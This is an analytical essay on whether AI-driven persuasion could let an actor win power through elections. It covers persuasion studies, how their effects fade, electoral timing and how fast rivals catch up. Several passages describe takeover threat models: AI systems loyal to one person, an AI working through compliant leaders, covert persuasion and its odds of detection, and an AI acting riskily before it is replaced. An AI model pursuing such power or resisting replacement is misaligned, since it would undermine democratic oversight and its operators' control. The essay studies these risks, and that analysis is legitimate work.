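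The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how much opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate.

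### What remains after a month and after ten months

All three studies went back to participants later.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Immediate shift | Follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 responses | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points | 1 month | 36–42% (one model, GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 2,306 Americans | Earlier ratings, and a chatbot for the other candidate | 2–3 points | 1 month | About a third |
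| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 people in the three opinion experiments | Non-political chat, and human persuaders | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 14% |

The last row is the most informative for elections because it covers the longest period. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same statements again, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI therefore kept a larger share of its effect than people did, but its advantage over them shrank from more than five points to 1.5.

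Changes in people's feelings about political opponents seem to fade faster than changes in their opinions on policy. In one experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and some of them were given an explanation of how Republicans think about the environment. Those who got the explanation felt warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect disappeared within a week. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also found that most effects of its AI conversations did not last. Feelings about parties may be a special case because people see reminders of them in the news every day, but voters in a national campaign see those reminders too.

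Long before conversational AI, researchers found that the effects of persuasion faded quickly. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber and colleagues (2011) worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to randomize when and how heavily it advertised in different parts of the state in early 2006. Telephone polls of about 1,000 voters a day showed that the ads had a strong effect that soon disappeared.

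### A ten-point shift after 16 days and after 23 months

Suppose an actor moves a group of voters by 10 points, and the shift halves every month. After t months, the number of points left is

10 × (1/2)^t

About 7 points of a 10-point shift remain after 16 days, the time between dissolution and the vote in Japan's early election of 2026. Almost nothing remains after 23 months, roughly the wait from December 2026 to the next American general election. But if 40 per cent of the shift lasts indefinitely, 4 points remain after 23 months and also at the election after that.

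The ten-month follow-up measured a shift of 1.9 points, which fits neither assumption. If the AI's 12.9-point shift had halved every month, about a hundredth of a point would have remained. If 40 per cent of it had been permanent, about 5 points would have remained. The result suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and more slowly later. A fall to 40 per cent in the first month, followed by a halving about every six months, would match both the one-month and the ten-month figures.

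| Assumption | Left after 16 days | After 10 months | After 23 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every month | 6.9 points | 0.01 | Almost 0 |
| Falls to 40% in the first month, then stays there | 6.2 points | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Falls to 40% in the first month, then halves every six months | 6.2 points | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The third row combines figures from separate experiments with different models and issues, and nobody has measured an effect after 23 months. If the 14 per cent of the effect left at ten months never faded, the last figure would be 1.4 points instead of 0.3.

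Assumptions about how much persuasion fades hardly matter for an election 16 days away, because between 6 and 7 points remain in every case. A surge just before the vote, like Călin Georgescu's in Romania, has little time to fade. If the election is 23 months away, the result depends almost entirely on the assumption.

These figures apply only to voters who had the conversation. If the actor reached a fifth of the electorate, a remaining shift of 4 points among those voters would average 0.8 points across the whole electorate, and a remaining shift of 0.3 points would average 0.06.

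### Repeated conversations

An actor could offset the fading of persuasion by talking to the same voters again. Suppose each voter has one conversation a month, each conversation adds 10 points, and the shift halves every month. Over time, the total shift approaches 20 points just after each conversation and 10 points just before the next. It never exceeds 20 points, but the actor can maintain the gain for as long as the conversations continue.

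If 40 per cent of each shift were permanent, 23 monthly conversations would leave a lasting change of 92 points. That is impossible for a voter who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale and so can move only 50 points in either direction. Later conversations must therefore add less than earlier ones, but no one knows how much less. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated contact as a question for future research. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 turns from repeated persuasive conversations, should help answer it.

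Repetition also has a practical limit, because voters would have to keep coming back for months to discuss politics with the same side's chatbot. Those least interested in politics would probably get bored first, and they may also have the weakest opinions.

The length of an AI lead matters more if persuasion fades. An actor that wins voters over while its systems are the best can't then just wait for the election. It has to win them over again just before they vote, and by then its opponents may have caught up.

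### Paid participants and real voters

People in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. In the 2026 study they earned about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation. A campaign has to find voters who will talk for that long unpaid, and many of the willing ones already support it. Hackenburg and colleagues called this perhaps the most important limit on their 2025 results, because the long, detailed conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to get people to have outside a survey.

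Participants also heard one side at a time, whereas voters in a campaign hear from rival candidates, journalists, friends and relatives, and can ignore any of them. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the result would carry over to a real election. That knowledge may have put some people on their guard, so the experiment could also have understated the effect of a chatbot that did not reveal its purpose.

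Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were uncorrelated. In the study's fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. A campaign might therefore need one kind of conversation to win a supporter and another, close to polling day, to get that supporter to vote.

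Sceptics about AI's influence on elections can point to a long record of campaigns that changed very few votes. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments that predate modern chatbots. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. One of the rare exceptions was contact long before election day, which had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before the vote. The sceptics can add that AI does not increase the attention voters have to give or weaken their loyalties.

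That record is a good reason not to assume that the experimental effects will carry over to votes. It is weaker evidence that AI will have no effect, because the older experiments tested leaflets, phone calls, visits and ads, and no earlier campaign could afford to give every voter fifteen minutes of expert argument. Campaigns have reportedly begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, so better field evidence may come soon. Even a small effect from AI could be important. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point and noted that even this can matter a great deal in a close race.

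### How soon rivals catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the most capable systems by about four months. With that gap, an actor whose lead began in December 2026 would lose it in April 2027, about 19 months before the American election. Under the third assumption in the table, a 10-point shift achieved on the last day of the lead would shrink to about half a point by polling day. Opponents would also have those 19 months to respond, using systems as good as the actor's were in December.

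The four-month average may not hold for a particular system, because outsiders can compare only the models they have been able to test. If a company used a system in secret for six months before releasing it, and open models matched it four months after release, the lead would have lasted ten months. A company that never released the system could keep its lead even longer, since rivals would have no product to study and might not know they were behind.

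A lag also stays constant only while the followers improve as fast as the leader. If the leader's AI began to speed up the leader's research, rivals might take four months to match the system the leader started with and much longer to match the next one. The average lag can also overstate an actor's lead, because its closest competitor may be another company with closed models, perhaps only weeks behind.

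Rivals may catch up faster in persuasion than in other abilities. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had a small open model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the reply most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They concluded that even people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. This may be harder than they suggest, because the method relied on GPT-4o to choose the replies, and a rival without the conversation data could not have copied the result straight away.

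In the same study, training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and a hundred times as much added 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the final stages. An actor with a secret training method could therefore gain more than one with more computing power. These estimates come from models available by May 2025 and may not hold for much more capable systems.

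### Opponents with the same tools

The 13-point effect in the 2026 study is relative to no persuasion. If opponents also persuade voters, a campaign gains only the difference between the two effects. A campaign using AI would have about a 6-point advantage per conversation over one using professional canvassers. But the AI's advantage over people came from writing a lot very quickly, which any good language model can do, so opponents could remove most of it by adopting an ordinary model.

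Suppose the leader's system moves a voter 13 points, and an opponent's system, trained with a tenth of the computing power, moves the same voter 11.4 points the other way. If the two effects cancel, the leader gains 1.6 points, of which about 0.2 would remain after ten months. But voters might instead believe whichever side they heard last, or tire of both and keep their original opinion. The leader could also lose to an opponent that reached more people, since a 5-point shift among half the electorate has a larger total effect than a 13-point shift among a tenth of it.

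In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects everyone involved in elections to use AI tools soon, which would make access broadly equal unless someone restricts it. The outcome would then depend on how well each side used them. He also thinks that people who run covert influence campaigns may prefer open models on their own computers, because a company that hosts a model can detect and stop them. He still believes that AI could decide close contests.

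Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both sides in a contest rent their AI from the same few companies, those companies gain power over the result, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A company that wanted to help one candidate could give the other a weaker model or none. Open models limit this power because the other candidate could switch to one, but that model would be several months behind.

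## Could an actor with an AI lead win power within months?

An actor that kept its AI lead and its supporters would still need a lawful way into government. The argument that the electoral calendar would stop it from governing within months has four premises:

1. The power the actor wants requires public office.
2. People reach that office only through scheduled public votes.
3. The actor cannot move the dates of those votes.
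4. The actor's lead, or the effect of its persuasion, fades before the vote.

If an actor with an AI lead needs office, can reach it only through an election and cannot change the election date, it has to wait for the next vote and the end of the handover period. The wait would only delay its rise to power, unless its lead or its support faded first.

How well the argument works depends on who the actor is. The table gives a rough answer for six kinds.

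| Actor | Needs public office? | Needs a scheduled vote? | Unable to move the date? | Lead or effect likely to fade first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a new party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the vote is a year or more away |
| Head of an AI company | Not for influence | Not for an appointment | Yes, without an ally in office | Less likely, because the company controls its own releases |
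| Sitting prime minister | Already has it | Only to stay | Often not | No, if she can call a vote at once |
| Sitting president with a fixed term | Already has it | Only to stay | Yes | Depends on the time left in the term |
| Foreign state | Not for itself | Only if it wants a new government | Yes, but it can choose the country | Less likely, for the same reason |
| AI system acting for itself | Cannot hold it | Only if it works through a candidate | Yes, without an ally in office | Perhaps, because its operators may replace it |

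*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself show that catastrophe or permanent loss of control will follow. Anyone who predicts that an AI lead will end in either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction, including elections, fail.

### Influence without office

Only an office-holder can sign a law, command the army or appoint a minister, so the actor needs office if winning power means having that authority. But a foreign government may want only an end to sanctions, and the head of an AI company may want only a contract or lighter regulation. Current office-holders can grant these at any time.

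*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI system with its own goals might gain power through existing leaders. Until capable robots are common, the AI would need people to act for it in the physical world. In a strongly hierarchical government or company, it would have to influence only the leaders, who direct everyone below them. The paper's example is a dictator who does what the AI wants in return for technological or political advantages. Democratic leaders have to share more of their power, although an American president can still decide a great deal alone.

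Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, described a more gradual change in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In her example, the United States still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous state payments wins. A few very rich people decide foreign policy and investment. Qureshi, who interviewed her, wrote that the most important political question may be whether elections "continue to matter at all".

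If Hadshar is right, elections could be held on schedule and still protect nobody. But her example assumes AI that can do most or all human work. She said in December 2025 that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved further, and that the economic changes might take a long time. Her argument gives reason to doubt that elections will always protect voters, but little reason to expect a new government within months.

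### Office without a public vote

In many countries, people can reach office without a scheduled vote, because parties and parliaments often replace prime ministers between elections, sometimes within days. But the successor usually sits in parliament already or has allies there. An outsider with an AI lead would have to join that group or work through someone already in it.

An actor who did this secretly would also risk discovery. Bengio and colleagues note that some people are harder to persuade than others, so every attempt may reveal part of the plan. Suppose each approach to a legislator has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a public complaint, independently of the others. An actor who approached 323 legislators, the number whose nominations shut out every rival in Labour's 2026 leadership contest, would face a 96 per cent chance of at least one complaint, compared with 1 per cent for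 someone who approached only the prime minister. Secret persuasion is therefore much safer where one person decides. Bengio and colleagues add that an AI could lower the risk by building trust before trying to manipulate anyone, but that takes time.

An actor who argues openly has no secret that could leak, but may find professional politicians harder to persuade than the members of the public who took part in the experiments.

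### Who can move the date

In many parliamentary countries, the prime minister can change the date of an election, and an AI lead would give her a new reason to do so. Neither an American president nor an outsider has that power.

Suppose a leader can call an early election while she has an AI lead that will last only a few months. If a full term is 48 months and the lead raises her chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, an early election adds 0.3 × 48 = 14.4 months to the time she can expect to serve after the vote. She should call it if she has less than that left in her present term. If the lead raised her chance to 95 per cent, the threshold would be 21.6 months. Winning would give her four more years in office, even if the lead ended soon after the vote.

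Cancelling an election is harder. Hadshar argued that a government that did this today would face serious consequences, partly because people can strike. She thought those consequences might disappear if AI did all the work and the armed forces no longer needed human soldiers, although she did not consider a cancelled election the most likely outcome.

### How long a lead can last

A four-month lead would end long before an election two years away, but secret use of the AI or faster AI research could prolong it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) adds that a company could extend its lead by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on its competitors. If a government merged all advanced AI work into one national project, the lead could last many years.

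The last of these depends on politics, because the actor would need the current government's help to keep its lead until the next election. An outsider is unlikely to get that help. The head of an AI company might, and a president could order it directly.

Competition in persuasion looks closer for now. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models persuaded people more than real campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least, but a campaign that lost access to one persuasive model could probably rent another.

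The 2026 American midterms are a rough test case. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one side would use AI far more than the other and said Republicans looked best placed to benefit. Republicans then lost both chambers of Congress. The expected gap may never have opened, or Republicans might have lost more seats without AI. If they did have an AI advantage, it was too small to outweigh an unpopular president and high prices.

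An AI system acting on its own behalf may have to act before it is replaced. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system that knows its operators will soon shut it down or replace it may accept a higher risk of discovery for this reason. Such a system could not wait two years for an election, so it could not win power lawfully unless it could pass its goals to its successor.

### Three starting points

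Suppose an actor gains a four-month AI lead. The table compares three start dates for that lead: two in the United States, and one in Britain when the prime minister has just dissolved parliament.

| | US, 4 December 2026 | US, 1 July 2028 | Britain, after a dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to the vote | 704 | 129 | About 35 |
| Days to leading the government | 778 | 203 | About 36, if one party wins a majority |
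| Share of the time to the vote that the lead covers | 17% | 95% | 100% |
| Can a newcomer still enter? | Yes | In few races | Only within about eight days |

An American newcomer starting in December 2026 would have plenty of time to recruit candidates and meet the filing deadlines, but its AI lead would end in April 2027, long before the presidential campaign. Senators whose terms had not expired would also keep a new party from a Senate majority until January 2031 at the earliest. A faction that took over one of the two main parties could have the presidency and both chambers in January 2029, provided the party's remaining senators cooperated.

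A lead that began on 1 July 2028 would be far more useful, but getting on the ballot would be much harder. A four-month lead would last until 1 November, six days before the vote. By July, the presidential primaries will be over, and so will most filing periods for Congress if states keep their usual timetables. An independent could still file for president in some states. Many states also allow write-in votes. Lisa Murkowski won Alaska's Senate seat that way in 2010, but she was the incumbent.

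The actor's best chance would be to support someone already on the ballot. A party can also change its candidate this late, as the Democrats did in 2024. Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July, 107 days before the election, and a few thousand delegates made Kamala Harris the nominee about two weeks later. The change was possible only because Biden withdrew, and Harris lost the election. If the actor's candidate won in 2028, the candidate would take office six and a half months after the lead began. Of the two American dates, only this one would allow an actor to gain the presidency through an election within a year.

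In the British case, the lead lasts for the whole campaign, and persuasion has little time to fade. Getting voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot would probably be much harder than finding the computing power. In a country with 50 million voters, 14-minute conversations with half of them would take 350 million minutes. Spread over 35 days at 12 hours a day, that is about 14,000 conversations at once.

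The short timetable mainly helps the prime minister and anyone she supports. To get a majority, a new party would need at least 326 candidates before nominations closed, and 326 of them would have to win. If the prime minister suspected that an opponent had a powerful new AI system, she would also have a good reason not to call the election.

### Elections in several countries

Some actors can choose a country where an election is due soon, because they do not need to win in any particular one. A foreign state may want any new ally, and a company with users worldwide may want any government that will give it land and electricity for data centres.

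Suppose ten countries each vote every 48 months, and their calendars are independent. Each has a 6/48 chance of voting within six months of a random day, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 6/48)^10 = 0.74

or about 74 per cent. With n countries, the average wait for the first election is 48/(n + 1) months.

| Countries | Chance of at least one vote within 6 months | Average wait for the first vote |
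|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 24 months |
| 5 | 49% | 8 months |
| 10 | 74% | 4.4 months |
| 20 | 93% | 2.3 months |

If winners take office two months after the vote, an actor that wants an ally in government within six months needs an election within four. With ten countries, the chance of that is about 58 per cent. Early elections would raise these figures. The figures would be lower if the countries tended to vote in the same season, because their calendars would not be independent. An actor could look up most of the dates, so it would not rely on chance.

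These figures measure only the chance that an election takes place. To win it, the actor would need a suitable candidate in whichever country voted first, and local knowledge that may be hard to acquire in a few months. Winning may also be of little use, because an ally who governs a small country cannot regulate American AI companies or command the American armed forces. An actor that needs power in the United States depends on the American electoral calendar, however many other countries vote in the meantime.

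### What the actor gains by waiting

The argument from the calendar treats time as the actor's enemy, but its AI systems may improve during the wait. Researchers often measure progress in AI by the length of the tasks a system can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every d months, then after w months it has grown by a factor of

2^(w/d)

The 778 days from 4 December 2026 to the next presidential inauguration are about 25.6 months.

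| Wait | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 26 days (Japan in 2026, from dissolution to prime minister) | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 203 days (1 July 2028 to the inauguration) | 3.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 778 days (4 December 2026 to the inauguration) | 84-fold | 13-fold |

At the faster rate, a system that could do one hour of skilled work when the actor began to wait could do 84 hours of it by the end of the wait. But the actor has to win votes by polling day, which comes earlier, when the system could do about 55 hours of skilled work, or 10 hours at the slower rate.

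The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and task length does not measure persuasion. Nobody has shown that persuasion rises with task length at the rate it rose with computing power in the 2025 experiments, about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase. If it did, 84-fold growth in task length would add about three points. The actor would probably gain more from better planning, legal research and help with recruiting candidates than from more convincing chatbots.

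Rivals' AI also improves during the wait. If it stays four months behind and the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, the actor's systems can handle tasks twice as long as its rivals' can, both at the start and after 778 days. Waiting therefore gives the actor no extra advantage over these rivals, but it may give a large one over courts, election officials and voters if their ability to detect and respond to the actor's actions stays about the same.

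*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a more general version of this problem, in which AI brings a century of technological progress in ten years while many political institutions keep their "rigid schedules". At that pace, the 778 days would see as much progress as about 21 years at the old rate, and a president's four-year term as much as 40. Schedules can be hard to change even when people want to hurry. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a key American meeting on approving a vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law required at least 15 days' public notice.

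### An ally who wins on schedule

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a route to power that needs no change to the electoral calendar. In July 2027, the head of the leading American AI company begins to worry that the government will take control of his company. By the end of August, the company's AI systems are loyal to him. Early in 2028, the government merges rival projects into his, which had a lead of three to six months. A politician close to him wins the presidential election on its normal date and makes him a special adviser. He then fills the president's staff with his own people and becomes the real ruler.

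Although the AI in the story is far better than any human at persuasion, the candidate friendly to the CEO must wait 16 months from July 2027 for the election and another two for the inauguration. The candidate still wins because the CEO keeps his lead during the wait, partly because the existing government shuts down his competitors before the vote. The CEO did not need the election to become an adviser, since the previous president could have appointed him at any time, but it gives him a friend in office for at least four years.

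Members of the AI Futures Project team guess that the chance of a CEO using AI to become a dictator is between 2 and 20 per cent, if AI systems do not themselves take over. The scenario depends on one company having a commanding lead, and the team accepts that a single group would find it harder to act alone if its rivals were close behind.

### Leaders who already hold office

A newcomer must first get into office, which a sitting leader already holds. Forethought considers heads of state, leaders of AI projects and military officials the people most likely to seize power with AI. One of its scenarios starts with lawful elections. A head of state brings all advanced AI development under a new agency and gets exclusive use of its systems. His party wins by landslides, and he later invokes emergency powers. Finally, he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own.

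The last step would be illegal in the United States, where the president has no power to dissolve Congress. But an electoral calendar limits only people who obey it or can be forced to. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but most established democracies have avoided them because soldiers and officials refused to take part. Forethought's main concern is that AI systems loyal to one person could replace those soldiers and officials. This would require much more capable AI than existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025, and governments and armies would have to trust that AI with important work.

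A leader with an AI advantage can benefit from a fixed term without breaking any rules. If an American president had gained such an advantage on 4 December 2026, he would have had 778 days left in office, the same time a newcomer would have had to wait to replace him. Congress could remove him only by impeachment. In the Senate that meets in January 2027, at least 11 Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats to convict him if every senator attended. Spain's parliament needed only eight days and a bare majority to replace its prime minister in 2018. A fixed term is a stronger barrier to a newcomer than a maximum term, but it also makes a president who misuses AI harder to remove.

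Term limits are meant to stop this protection from lasting indefinitely. The American constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so Donald Trump could use an AI advantage to help a successor but not to win again himself. In many countries, term limits have been easier to remove. Grothe and Vaughan (2026), writing for the democracy group Freedom House, report that a growing number of heads of state have abolished the term limits that applied to them. When Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986, he complained about African leaders who stayed too long. He later removed the country's limits and is still president at 81.

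Leaders who expect to lose office one day have a reason to be careful with AI persuasion. *Polarization by Design* (2025), a mathematical model of how elites might use cheaper persuasion, finds that they gain from a divided public because they can later shift it more easily. But if rival parties take turns in government, a leader who divides the public also makes it easier for the next government to sway. A leader who thought AI would keep his own party in power for good would not have this reason to hold back.

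Forethought recommends measures that would work between elections. Governments would not use their AI systems for partisan purposes, and the legislature as well as the executive would have access to advanced AI. Congress could then examine a president's use of AI without waiting for voters to replace him.

### Would people notice and resist?

Rival companies, other politicians and most voters would have strong reasons to stop an actor that tried to take power with AI. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an online forum, cites a friend of the author who thinks there is mostly an "efficient market for power". The friend meant that people adapt to new tricks and push back, so any easy way to gain power soon stops working.

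The author replies that ambitious people have taken over countries before, and that an AI could help many of them at once and then concentrate on those who made progress. It could also wait for a crisis, like the war that gave Lenin his chance after years of failure.

Backing many people improves the odds that one of them wins power. If each of 20 people had an independent 5 per cent chance of winning, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64 per cent. But if each also had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the chance of exposure would be 64 per cent too, and one exposure could end all 20 attempts if investigators traced them to the same source. Competition might be another obstacle. A reader commenting on the essay suggested that if AI made everyone more persuasive, many more people would compete for power, and it might end up more evenly spread. Hackenburg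 and colleagues also allow that persuasive AI could either concentrate or disperse power.

Hadshar agrees that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power. She thinks resistance could still fail because events move too fast for existing institutions, because people cannot work out what is happening, or because voters care more about other things, such as the size of their state payments. She adds that some AI companies and governments already seek an advantage over everyone else, although most people would be better off if nobody did.

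Romania's 2024 election supports both sides. Officials and judges stopped Călin Georgescu by annulling the election within 12 days of his first-round success, but they noticed the problem only after people had voted. If they had known about the campaign months earlier, a milder remedy might have been enough.

A long wait for an election gives investigators, journalists and rivals time to scrutinise an actor seeking power. An actor that started in the United States in December 2026 would have to avoid or survive that scrutiny for 704 days before the vote. In Britain, an actor that kept its plans secret until parliament was dissolved would have to avoid or survive it for only about 35 days.
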